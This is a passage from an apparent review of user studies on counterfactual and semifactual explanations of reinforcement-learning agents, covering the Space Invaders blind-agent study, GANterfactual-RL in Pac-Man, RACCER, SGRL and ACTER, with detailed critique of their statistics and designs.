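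The redrawn frames can hide a blind spot because the encoder drops any information that predicts the action, even if the agent doesn't respond to it. If an object the agent cannot see usually moves together with one it can see, the unseen object's position also predicts the action, and the generator may move both. An object that stays still is therefore stronger evidence of a blind spot than an object that moves is evidence that the agent sees it.

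### Did both kinds of frame help?

Olson and colleagues write that both kinds of explanation significantly helped participants. But in the group with retrieved frames, the number of right answers fell by five.

The claim seems to rest on a chi-square test comparing how many people answered "right agent", "wrong agent" and "can't tell" before and after. The test squares the change in each count, divides it by the count before, and adds the three results. The total is about 13.6 for redrawn frames and 13.8 for retrieved frames, which reproduces the paper's p-values of roughly 0.001. However, the test detects any change in the pattern of answers, whether or not people improved. For the retrieved frames, right answers contribute 25/19 to the total, and wrong answers, which stayed at nine, contribute 0. "Can't tell" rose from two to seven and contributes 25/2, or 12.5 of the 13.8, so the test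 mainly detected growing uncertainty.

The calculation also treats the first round of answers as a fixed standard, although they would vary from one sample of people to another. Allowing for chance in both rounds lowers the totals to 8.6 (p about 0.014) and 3.5 (p about 0.17).

Even this version assumes that different people answered in each round, when the same people answered twice. A suitable test counts only those who switched between a right answer and any other. The totals do not show who switched, but they limit the possible p-values. For redrawn frames, the p-value must lie between 0.002 and 0.021, so the improvement is significant in every case. For retrieved frames, it cannot be below 0.06, so the decline may be due to chance. The paper gives p = 0.1432 for the decline and a second p-value for the improvement, 10⁻⁹. That second value is far too small for a test of this kind, which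 would give 0.002 if ten people switched to the right answer and nobody switched away from it.

The comparison between the groups is more convincing than either group's change over time. After the explanations, 27 people who saw redrawn frames picked the right agent, compared with 14 who saw retrieved frames (p about 0.0003), and 18 compared with 5 named the flaw (p about 0.0006). Both groups had the same extra time and practice, and the redrawn-frames group had started slightly behind. It is reasonable to conclude that redrawn frames helped people find this flaw, and helped much more than retrieved ones. It is less certain how much redrawn frames improved on no explanation, because no group answered twice without seeing one.

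### What made the task easier

Participants knew that one agent was defective and that the defect was in its sensors, so they could immediately look for an object it ignored. People checking a real system usually don't have this information. Because no trial included two normal agents, the study did not measure how often people would report a flaw where none existed.

Participants also saw a chart summarizing their own answers about the frames. A ship that stays put is easy to overlook in one pair of frames, and a running tally makes the pattern much easier to see. The chart could be a sensible part of a real tool, but some of the benefit may come from the chart rather than the frames. Both groups saw the chart, so it does not explain the difference between them.

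Olson and colleagues changed a generator setting for the flawed agent so that the changes in its frames would be visible. They could do this because they knew which agent was flawed. Someone using the method to find an unknown flaw would have to tune the generator without that knowledge, and might not know whether an object stood still because the agent ignored it or because the setting was wrong. The researchers did not test people on frames made with the same settings for both agents.

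Later researchers have tried designs that are harder to pass by guessing. In *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, Dodge (2022) presents a test that asks people to rank agents, and a way to produce agents that vary in controlled ways. Four agents, for example, can be ranked in 24 orders, while the Space Invaders study offered two choices. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study with a driving agent whose behavior changed after a trigger event. Participants explored the agent with their assigned tool, picked the trigger from four options and described the change in their own words. The written answer makes it easier to tell an informed choice from a lucky guess.

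There has been little work on whether redrawn frames would help with more complicated agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counted only five methods that generate counterfactual states. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual methods for such agents only in simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games.

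### When an explanation is worse than none

The decline from 19 to 14 correct answers suggests that a poor explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, but it is weak evidence on its own. The statistics are uncertain, and the number of wrong answers did not rise. In total, there were five fewer right answers and five more "can't tell" answers. Some of the original 19 were probably lucky guesses, and someone who stops guessing may score lower without understanding any less. An overseer who admits to being unsure is also less dangerous than one who confidently picks the wrong agent.

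*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger hint. Its 29 participants watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The best automatic explanations came from a language model given the relevant branch of a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. With these, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, about 14 times as high as with explanations from a language model given only examples of the agent's behavior, and 18 times as high as with a plain printout of the tree's rules.

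Dividing these ratios implies that both weaker explanations cut the odds of a correct prediction to between a fifth and a third of what they were with no explanation. If people got half their predictions right unaided, they would get about 20% right with the weaker explanations. The study did not test that comparison directly, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations, and they liked explanations based on examples of behavior about as much as the best automatic ones. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent.

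In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. People practiced chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves, then solved new puzzles alone. One group read empty remarks such as "This move is the most advantageous", another learned what the move achieved, for example that it attacked the king and a rook at once, and a third got no explanations. On the new puzzles, where solving faster and with fewer mistakes earned a higher score, the group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, the group with empty ones 0.102 and the group with none 0.110. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey alone could have missed that difference. The test measured chess skill rather than understanding of the program.

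In both of these studies, as with the retrieved frames, an explanation could be unhelpful without being false. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness itself in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They told 200 people that an AI was sorting curves into two classes, and highlighted the part of each curve that supposedly determined its class. The highlight either covered the true region completely or was shifted to overlap it by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants then predicted the class of new curves from the highlights. They were right 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% expected by chance.

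Every group saw highlights, so this experiment cannot show that the bad ones did harm. It does show that highlights can become nearly useless while still pointing at the right region more than half the time. Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments, on identifying birds, recognizing architectural styles and solving logic puzzles, in which plainly wrong explanations made people perform worse. Those experiments measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, so people may have done worse because they relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, rather than because they misunderstood how it worked. In the experiment with curves, people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only in the group whose highlights were fully correct.

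## Pac-Man agents with different goals

People could identify the blind Space Invaders agent just by noticing an object that never moved. That clue doesn't help distinguish two agents that react to the same object in different ways, such as a Pac-Man agent that hunts ghosts and one that flees from them. In 2023, Huber and colleagues built a new image generator, GANterfactual-RL, and tested whether its frames helped people work out such agents' goals.

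In one example, Pac-Man does not take the shortest path to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have recognized the path. In a redrawn frame without the ghost, the agent takes the path, which suggests that the ghost was the reason. This inference holds only if the agent actually takes the path in the redrawn frame, so validity matters much more here than for the blind agent.

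### Translating a frame from one action to another

Huber and colleagues treat each action as a class of images. All frames in which the agent goes left form one class, and those in which it goes right form another. To generate a counterfactual state, they translate a frame from one class to the other using StarGAN, a neural network design that its developers had tuned on pictures of faces.

The generator G takes a frame s and a requested action a′ and produces a new frame, G(s, a′). A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated frames. For each one, it outputs a realism score and predicts the agent's action. Training combines three loss terms.

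The adversarial loss makes the generated frames more realistic. The discriminator learns to score real frames high and generated ones low, while the generator learns to produce frames that score high. A penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply between similar frames.

The classification loss enforces the requested action. On real frames, the discriminator learns to predict what the agent did. The generator then has to reduce

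−log D(a′ | G(s, a′)),

where D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the requested action. At a probability of 0.2 the loss is 1.6, and at 0.9 it is 0.1.

The reconstruction loss is meant to preserve everything that has no bearing on the action. The generator translates the frame to the requested action a′ and then back to the original action a, and pays for every difference from the original frame:

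‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁.

If the generator erases a pill unnecessarily, it will probably fail to put the pill back in the right place. This term has ten times the weight of the other two in the total.

The last two terms only approximate their aims. The classification loss uses the discriminator's imitation of the agent instead of the agent. The method therefore needs only frames and actions and works with any kind of agent, but the discriminator can assign the target action to a new frame even when the agent would not take that action. The reconstruction loss doesn't compare the new frame with the original, so it doesn't penalize a large change that the generator can undo.

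The preparation of the training data also affected validity. Huber and colleagues recorded 400,000 frames per agent, with one action in five chosen at random for variety. They left out the frames with random actions, removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. When they skipped this preparation for one agent, validity fell from 59% to 45%.

### How often the frames changed the action

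Huber and colleagues compared their generator with the one from the Space Invaders study on five agents. Three played Pac-Man, and the other two were the normal and blind agents from that study.

| Agent | Validity, new method | Validity, older method | Sparsity, new method | Sparsity, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue-ghost | 59% | 28% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pac-Man, power-pill | 49% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
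| Pac-Man, fear-ghost | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, blind | 53% | 17% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The older method's figures are close to what a generator would achieve if its output did not depend on the requested action. If every available action were requested equally often, then whatever the agent did in the generated frames, it would match the request 20% of the time in Pac-Man, which has five actions here, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. The older method did clearly better only for the blue-ghost agent.

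Most frames of the kind that had helped people find the blind agent therefore did not make it take the intended action. Anyone who had used those frames to learn when the agent shoots or turns left would have been wrong more than 80% of the time.

The validity test is imperfect. The agents take the last four frames as input, which lets them detect movement, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of that frame, so the input showed no movement. Some of the failures may be due to the missing movement rather than the generated frame.

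### The preregistered study

In Pac-Man, the player eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase the player. Eating a power pill temporarily turns the ghosts blue, and the player can eat blue ghosts for a large bonus. Huber and colleagues trained three agents on different rewards and measured how each performed over 50 games.

| Agent | Reward during training | Average score | Average steps survived |
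|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own points, highest for blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | Only for eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | 1 for every step without being caught | 944 | 6,490 |

They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 for each group. All participants played Pac-Man and passed a quiz on the rules. For each agent, they then saw five frames selected with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and the action the agent took in each. The control group saw only this. In the other two groups, each frame also had a slider that gradually blended it into a counterfactual state, made with the older method for one group and the new method for the other.

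To identify each agent's strategy, participants selected up to two objects and could earn one point per agent. They averaged 0.80 points out of 3 in the control condition, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new method. Randomly selecting one of the five objects other than Pac-Man for each agent would earn 0.6 points on average, so control participants, who saw only the original frames, learned little about the agents' goals.

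Participants who saw the new method's frames did significantly better than those in the control condition (p = 0.001). A randomly chosen participant from the first group would do better than one from the control group about 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

This gain is notable because many of the new frames were probably wrong. If the 15 frames each participant saw were typical for their agents, about seven did not produce the labeled action. With the older method, about twelve would have failed to do so.

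### How solid is the gain?

All the tests were one-tailed, so each could only detect a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. This is legitimate for preregistered predictions, but it halves the p-value when the difference is in that direction. In two-tailed tests, the new method's advantage over the control condition would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.002, but its advantage over the older method would not, because the p-value would rise from 0.038 to about 0.08.

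Huber and colleagues had also predicted that the older method's frames would mislead people and leave them with a worse understanding than the control condition. The difference was in the opposite direction (p = 0.953 for the predicted direction), and they concluded that even these frames had improved understanding. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is only weak evidence for that conclusion.

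The exclusions are a bigger concern because they could have raised the explanation groups' averages even if the explanations taught nothing. Huber and colleagues removed people who gave nonsensical answers, finished much too quickly or never looked at any of the counterfactual states. The last rule could not apply to the control condition, which had no counterfactual states. All 30 people in the control condition stayed in, compared with 28 who saw the older method's frames and 23 who saw the new method's. Since the other two rules removed nobody from the control condition, the last rule probably accounts for most of the nine exclusions. People who never look at the counterfactual states may also be careless in other ways, and the rule removed them only from the explanation groups.

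The published averages imply that the 23 people who saw the new frames earned about 38 points in total. If the seven excluded people had all scored zero, the average for all 30 would have been 1.27, still well above the control condition's 0.80. If they had scored like the control condition, it would have been 1.45. The exclusions therefore cannot explain the whole gain, although they may have inflated it. The lead over the older method is less secure, since it would shrink from 0.47 points to 0.17 if the excluded people in both groups had scored zero.

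The scoring rule may have inflated the gain too. A participant who ticks power pills and ghosts for the power-pill agent gets nothing, but one who ticks power pills and Pac-Man gets the point. An explanation that draws attention to Pac-Man can therefore raise scores by leading participants to use their second tick on Pac-Man, which carries no penalty. Huber and colleagues found that the groups differed in how often they ticked Pac-Man much as they differed in their scores. Rescoring only the participants who did not tick Pac-Man would show whether this mattered.

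Unlike the Space Invaders study, this one had no group that saw real frames from other moments, so some of the gain may come from seeing more of the game.

### Knowing the goal without choosing the right agent

Participants next compared the agents in pairs. For each pair, they chose which agent should play on their behalf to earn more points and which to survive longer. Huber and colleagues left out one of the six choices, the survival choice between the blue-ghost and power-pill agents, because those two survive almost equally long. While choosing, participants could see their earlier descriptions of the agents and the same frames and explanations.

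Neither kind of counterfactual state led to significantly better choices. The group that saw the new frames had been best at identifying strategies, but it did slightly worse here than the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Huber and colleagues argue that choosing an agent also requires knowing the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points. The fear-ghost agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scores less than half as much, because it rarely earns the large bonuses for eating ghosts. Someone who correctly sees that an agent avoids ghosts may therefore make the mistake of picking it to earn points.

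The results fit this account, but the study did not test it directly. If it is right, the explanations should have helped with the two survival questions, which people can answer once they know that an agent avoids ghosts, but not with the three questions about points. Huber and colleagues reported only the total over all five questions, so this cannot be checked. Another test would be to tell people each agent's goal. If they still chose badly, it would mean they lacked knowledge of the game.

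### Better scores and lower satisfaction

Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale after each task. The control group, which saw no counterfactual states, averaged 3.77 after strategy identification and 3.75 after agent choice. The group shown the older method's frames averaged 3.20 and 3.14. The control group was significantly more satisfied after both tasks, although its strategy scores were lower.

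Huber and colleagues expected the new frames to raise satisfaction above the control condition's level, but their one-tailed tests found no evidence of this. The p-values of 0.996 after the first task and 0.967 after the second suggest a difference in the opposite direction, and two-tailed tests would give about 0.008 and 0.07. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024), the first author's dissertation, accordingly describes people in both explanation groups as less satisfied than those in the control condition.

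There are several possible reasons. Participants complained about visual flaws in the redrawn frames, and interpreting the frames took extra effort. Huber also points out that each participant saw only one condition. People in the control condition did not know what the other conditions offered, while the others could focus on the flaws in the explanations they saw. Letting the same people try several kinds of explanation would show how much this matters.

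### Saliency maps and reward decomposition

Huber and colleagues compared their result with two earlier studies of Pac-Man agents. They reported that participants achieved 37% of the maximum score for understanding the agents with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual states and 60% with reward decomposition. The figure for counterfactual states should be 55%, since the score was 1.65 out of 3. The three percentages come from tests with different questions and scoring rules, so comparing how much each explanation improved scores within its own study is more informative.

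A saliency map highlights the parts of a frame that contributed most to the agent's decision. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people videos of three Pac-Man agents. The clips showed either moments that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected or random moments, with or without a green saliency map overlaid. Participants gained points for ticking relevant objects and lost points for ticking irrelevant ones.

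| Moments shown | Strategy score without saliency maps | Strategy score with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Selected | 2.50 | 2.55 |

With selected moments, the saliency maps made almost no difference. With random moments, people who saw the maps scored lower, although a two-tailed test would give about p = 0.07. Selecting the moments had a much larger effect and also helped people choose between agents. Without saliency maps, people picked the higher-scoring agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons after watching selected moments and in 1.63 after watching random ones (p = 0.014). Everyone in the 2023 study saw selected moments, so the counterfactual states may have had less room to improve people's choices.

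Participants said the green areas were hard to see and interpret. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not learned what was important. Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the highlighting. Among participants shown selected moments, those who saw the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, averaging 2.13 points compared with 1.50, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

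The 2021 study also removed inattentive participants, but its rule applied to all four groups because it was based on how often people played and paused the videos, which everyone had. A similar rule based on the original frames would have avoided the imbalance in the 2023 study.

Reward decomposition requires an agent trained to learn each action's value separately for each kind of reward. The agent adds up these values to choose an action. A bar chart can then show, for example, that the agent expects most of its points from power pills and few from blue ghosts. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested such charts on 159 people with Pac-Man agents and 127 with agents driving on a simulated highway. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

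The charts improved accuracy in both environments, with p below 0.001 in every Pac-Man comparison and between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway. Selecting important moments improved accuracy in Pac-Man when there were no charts (p = 0.002), but had no significant overall benefit when people had charts. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

The charts worked less well when an agent's preferences were close. One Pac-Man agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills. 20% of the people who saw charts for random moments got this right, as did 31% of those who saw charts for selected moments. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For that agent, 55% of people answered correctly with charts for selected moments, compared with 44% with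 charts for random moments and 18% with random clips alone.

Huber concludes from these studies that, when they have the choice, researchers should prefer agents with built-in explanations to explanations added after training. The evidence is weaker than this recommendation suggests. Participants with bar charts had to say which reward an agent preferred, and the bars showed the expected amount of each reward. Participants with counterfactual states had to infer the goal from changes in a picture. The researchers themselves suggested that the charts may have been too well suited to the task. A fair comparison would give both kinds of explanation to people judging the same agents with the same questions. Counterfactual states also have the practical advantage that researchers can generate them for an agent someone else has already trained.

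Other researchers have since built on this work. Huber reports that in 2024 Samadi and colleagues combined a similar generator with saliency maps, and that Pierson and colleagues adopted and expanded the design of the user studies.

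## Grid-world counterfactuals that the agent can reach

The image generators in the Atari studies generate an altered frame without checking whether the agent could ever reach that situation. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) introduced a search method called Reachable and Certain Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning. It tries sequences of actions from the current state and looks for a resulting state in which the agent would choose the other action. A later version of the paper, *RACCER* (2024), compares the method with GANterfactual-RL, the generator from the Pac-Man study.

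### Scoring the path to a counterfactual state

RACCER builds on Gajcin and Dusparic's earlier argument that closeness should include the number of steps between two states. But counting steps is not enough if outcomes depend on chance. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who could get the missing income in one action by buying a lottery ticket, but would almost always have to buy a great many. RACCER therefore scores the whole path of actions leading to a counterfactual state on three criteria, with lower scores being better.

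Reachability, R, is the number of actions on the path, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Fidelity, F, measures how far the path departs from the agent's usual behavior. The method converts action values into probabilities, multiplies the probabilities of all the actions on the path, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent would have gone to a door if it had picked up a red key, but it nearly always picks up the blue one. A picture of it holding the red key would misrepresent how it usually behaves.

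Stochastic certainty, S, accounts for chance. The method replays the path ten times and records the share of replays that do not end with the agent choosing the desired action.

The total to minimize is L = R + F + S, with equal weights in the experiments.

### One grid, two ways to get a shot

The user study used a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon. A shot works only from the dragon's row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls stand in the middle column. The agent can chop them down from a neighboring square, and the penalty is larger for walls. Trees can regrow and walls can reappear.

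In an invented example, the agent is in column 2 of the top row and the dragon is in column 4, with a wall between them in column 3. The rest of column 3 is clear. The agent moves down, and someone asks why it did not shoot.

A grid without the wall differs from the original in one square. The agent could produce it by chopping, but it would do so only 5% of the time, and in four replays out of ten the wall reappears before it can fire. It could also walk around the wall by going down, right and right again, which puts it directly below the dragon. It would choose each of those moves with 90% probability, and it ends up shooting in nine replays out of ten. With a limit of five actions, the scores are:

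| Path | Reachability | Fidelity | Stochastic certainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the wall | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| Walk around it | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

RACCER would show the agent standing below the dragon. It would never evaluate a grid in which the dragon has moved to the agent's column, because the agent's actions can't move the dragon.

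This choice can make the agent's reasons harder to see. The wall is the reason the agent did not shoot, and removing it would show that directly. The picture RACCER selects shows where the agent will probably shoot from three moves later, and the viewer has to work out how the wall affected the agent's decision. Such a picture may help viewers predict the agent more than it helps them understand its reasons.

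### Searching the tree of moves

Six actions can form 7,776 different sequences of five, so the method explores selectively. It builds a tree in which each point is a state and each branch an action. In every round it walks down from the current state to the edge of the tree, adds the states that each available action could lead to, scores them with L, and passes the scores back up. On the way down, it picks the action with the highest value of

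Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a)).

Here Q(n, a) is the average score found so far after taking action a at point n, where a lower L gives a higher score. N(n) is the number of times the search has visited that point, and N(n, a) is the number of times it has tried a there. The constant C sets how strongly the search favors actions it has rarely tried. If C is 1 and a point has had 20 visits, an action tried twice gets a bonus of 1.22 and one tried ten times gets 0.55. After 300 rounds, the method shows the state with the lowest L among those in which the agent would take the desired action.

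Every counterfactual that RACCER returns is therefore valid by construction. In the dragon grid, only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were valid, and 24% of its grids broke the rules of the game, for example by putting a wall outside the middle column. However, RACCER found a counterfactual for only 75.4% of 500 questions. About two-thirds of the failures involved an action that a well-trained agent would never take there, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. It would be useful to tell the user that the agent would never take that action, but RACCER has no way to show this in a picture.

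The search also needs a simulator that it can reset and replay, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out, and it is slow. Gajcin reports 44 seconds per explanation in the dragon grid and about an hour in simulated farming and highway driving. Faster variants replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best action sequences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* applied all of these methods to a simulated bike-sharing network. The tree search took 191 seconds per explanation, and the fastest variant took 35. A generator rewritten for non-image data took under a millisecond after many hours of training, but only 82% of its states were plausible, compared with 100% for the searches. Nobody has tested the bike-sharing explanations on users, which the paper names as a limitation.

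### One more correct prediction in twenty

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online for the user study and split them into two groups. After attention checks, 58 people remained in the group that saw counterfactual states from GANterfactual-RL and 63 in the group that saw states from RACCER. The checks applied to both groups, whereas the exclusion rule in the Pac-Man study could only remove people who were given explanations.

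Participants studied two agents in turn. For each, they saw ten training states with the agent's action, plus one counterfactual state in which it would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. They then predicted its action in ten new states without explanations. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV supplied the 20 states, which the researchers divided at random between training and test. The original version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV returned mostly states in which the agent should shoot, so they modified it to get a wider range of action values.

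The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of actions correctly and the other group 70.94% (one-tailed p = 0.0185). Over 20 predictions, that is 15.2 correct answers compared with 14.2. The difference would still be significant in a two-tailed test (p ≈ 0.04).

The gain is real but hard to attribute to reachability. Gajcin and Dusparic showed participants only grids that obeyed the rules, but they don't mention filtering for validity. If the generator's 58% validity rate held for the study material, about eight of the 20 counterfactual states shown for each agent were wrong about what the agent would do, while all of RACCER's were right. Twenty correct extra examples could improve predictions whether or not the agent can easily reach those states. Gajcin and Dusparic also suggest that the generator did poorly on standard measures because its developers had optimized it for images rather than grids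 of discrete objects. A fairer test of reachability would compare RACCER with a search that also returns only valid states but ignores the length and likelihood of the path to them.

The study also had no control condition without explanations, so it cannot show that RACCER helped people more than the training states alone would have. Choosing at random among six actions would be right 17% of the time, but people who know the rules can do far better without learning anything about a particular agent. For example, they would guess that a competent agent shoots when it has a clear line to the dragon. The generator's states may also have misled people, in which case part of RACCER's lead would come from misleading them less.

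### Predicting two agents without telling them apart

One of the two agents took longer routes around walls to avoid the cost of chopping them, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. After studying both, participants picked which agent they would use to keep costs down and which they would use to finish quickly.

People who had seen RACCER's states chose correctly 53.17% of the time (67 of 126 answers), and the others 58.62% (68 of 116; p = 0.6509 for the difference). They were choosing between two agents, so guessing would be right half the time, and neither group did clearly better than that. Even the higher result gives a p-value of about 0.08 against chance, treating each person's two answers as independent.

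In the Pac-Man study, Huber and colleagues could argue that participants understood the agents but not the game. That defense is weaker here, because the questions almost restated the agents' preferences. Participants needed to know only which agent avoided walls and that walls carried a high penalty. Gajcin's explanation is that counterfactual states clarify single decisions but are less suited to revealing an agent's overall preferences. The prediction scores are compatible with this, because if both agents act alike in most test states, people can predict about three-quarters of their actions and still miss the one behavior that distinguishes them.

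Participants also rated the explanations on seven qualities. They found RACCER's significantly more useful (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190). Ratings of how actionable, reliable or trustworthy the explanations seemed did not differ significantly (p = 0.7901 for trustworthiness). Only the result for usefulness would remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests. Higher usefulness ratings went with better action prediction but not with better agent choice, where the RACCER group did slightly worse.

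It is also unclear how well the comparison extends to defective agents. Gajcin and Dusparic expected the generator to perform worse with half-trained agents, whose choices are more erratic. In their 2024 tests, which involved no users, the share of its grids that satisfied the rules fell from 76% to 47%. When Gajcin repeated the tests for the 2025 dissertation, again without users, the share rose from 32% to 54%.

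### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have refused the loan even if their salary had been twice as high. Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) applied this idea to agents in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. A semifactual state differs from the original, but the agent still chooses the same action.

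Like RACCER, SGRL searches for short paths that fit the agent's habits, but it favors unlikely events instead of likely ones. It also favors paths where the agent's action could easily have changed. Both criteria are meant to find cases where the listener would have expected a different result, because an "even if" explanation is more informative there. SGRL-Advance searches states the agent could reach in the future, while SGRL-Rewind goes back a few steps and searches for other ways events could have unfolded.

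The researchers divided 90 people into three groups, one for each version and one for S-GEN, a method developed for programs that make single decisions. Participants saw nine training examples from the dragon grid, with semifactual states to explain why the agent had not chopped or shot. They then predicted its actions in further states without explanations.

| Explanations | Correct predictions |
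|---|---|
| S-GEN | 68.62% |
| SGRL-Rewind | 75.00% |
| SGRL-Advance | 77.58% |

None of the differences was significant, but the groups were only about half the size of those in the RACCER study, so this is not good evidence that the methods are equally helpful. The nine-point gap between S-GEN and SGRL-Advance is larger than the five-point gap that was significant in that study. As in the RACCER study, there was no control group that made predictions without seeing explanations. There was also no group that saw counterfactual states, so the experiment does not show whether "even if" or "if only" explanations teach people more about an agent.

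Ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. The midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale is 3, but Gajcin and colleagues call the ratings encouraging because all the averages were above 2.5.

Two other user studies of semifactuals measured people's preferences and did not ask them to predict decisions. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023), Kenny and Huang, who developed S-GEN, showed people three accepted and three rejected loan applications. People rated semifactuals significantly more useful than counterfactuals for the accepted loans. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), Aryal and Keane asked 15 people to choose between a bare semifactual, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", and one that added a reason, such as a fair credit score. Participants preferred the version with a reason for 69%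 of accepted loans and 80% of rejected ones.

Users' preferences are a particularly poor substitute for measuring understanding here. Gajcin and colleagues cite work by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne suggesting that semifactuals make an outcome seem more correct and harder to change, and therefore more convincing. They present this as an advantage, but hearing that a defective agent would have done the same thing under other conditions could make its mistake look like a sound decision. None of these studies included a defective agent.

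## Highway crashes and unearned confidence

RACCER searches forward from a state for another state in which the agent would act differently. After a failure, people more often ask what the agent should have done instead. *ACTER* (Actionable CounTerfactual Sequences for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Outcomes; Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) introduces a method to answer that question and tests it with 60 people, using crashes on a simulated highway. People who learned what the agent should have done reported more confidence than those who learned only which action had mattered, but they were no better at diagnosing new crashes.

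### Rewriting the last five actions

The agent drives on a multi-lane road and picks one of five actions at each step: move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. When it crashes, a counterfactual state might show that it would have been safe in the left lane, but this doesn't help if another car was blocking that lane moments earlier. ACTER therefore starts from the actual situation five steps before the crash and changes the actions that followed.

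With five possible actions at each of five steps, there are 3,124 alternatives to the sequence the agent chose. ACTER replays a candidate sequence with the other cars behaving as they did in the original run, and rejects it if the agent still crashes. The paper calls this requirement validity, although it tests only whether the agent avoids the crash, not whether it would choose the new actions. ACTER then scores the remaining candidates on four properties.

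Proximity is the share of the five actions that differ from the original, and sparsity is the number that differ, so on the highway they measure the same thing. They differ only when actions are amounts, such as liters of water in the farming task that the researchers also used. Recency favors late changes. A change made i steps before the crash adds i/15 to the score, and lower scores are better. (The printed formula omits the i, but the reported values require it.) ACTER also reruns each candidate with the other cars behaving differently and records how often the candidate avoids a crash.

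In this invented example, four candidates all pass the first replay:

| Change to the agent's actions | Actions changed | Recency score | Crash avoided in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down 1 step before the crash | 1 | 0.07 | 60% |
| Move right 3 steps before | 1 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Slow down 4 steps before | 1 | 0.27 | 85% |
| Slow down 2 and 3 steps before | 2 | 0.33 | 95% |

ACTER drops the option of slowing down four steps before the crash, because moving right also takes one change, comes later and works more often. Each of the other three options beats every alternative on at least one property, so ACTER keeps them all and lets the user choose. RACCER instead adds its scores together and returns only the best option. ACTER finds candidates with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, which starts with 50 variations on the agent's own actions, then recombines and alters the best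 ones over five generations.

The trained agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. ACTER found at least one alternative for 89% of the crashes, with an average of 2.36 alternatives each, and these avoided a crash in 85% of reruns. By comparison, changing only the action at the moment HIGHLIGHTS ranked as most important prevented 23% of the crashes. Changing the action where the agent was least certain prevented 53%.

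ACTER's search does not use the agent's policy. If it inserts a move to the right, it does not account for how the agent would have driven from the new lane. The resulting explanation describes a change that would have prevented the crash. It would be the same for any agent that had driven into that crash in the same way, so it doesn't explain why this agent failed to avoid it.

### The same explanation with the remedy removed

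Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online and split them into two groups. Both groups studied ten crashes with explanations from ACTER. One group learned which action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. This comparison is cleaner than most in the field because the explanations differed in a single piece of information.

Participants then saw new crashes without explanations. For each, they had to identify the action that could have been changed and say how to prevent the crash. The researchers dropped one of the ten test crashes because of a display error.

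| | Action and remedy shown | Only action shown |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

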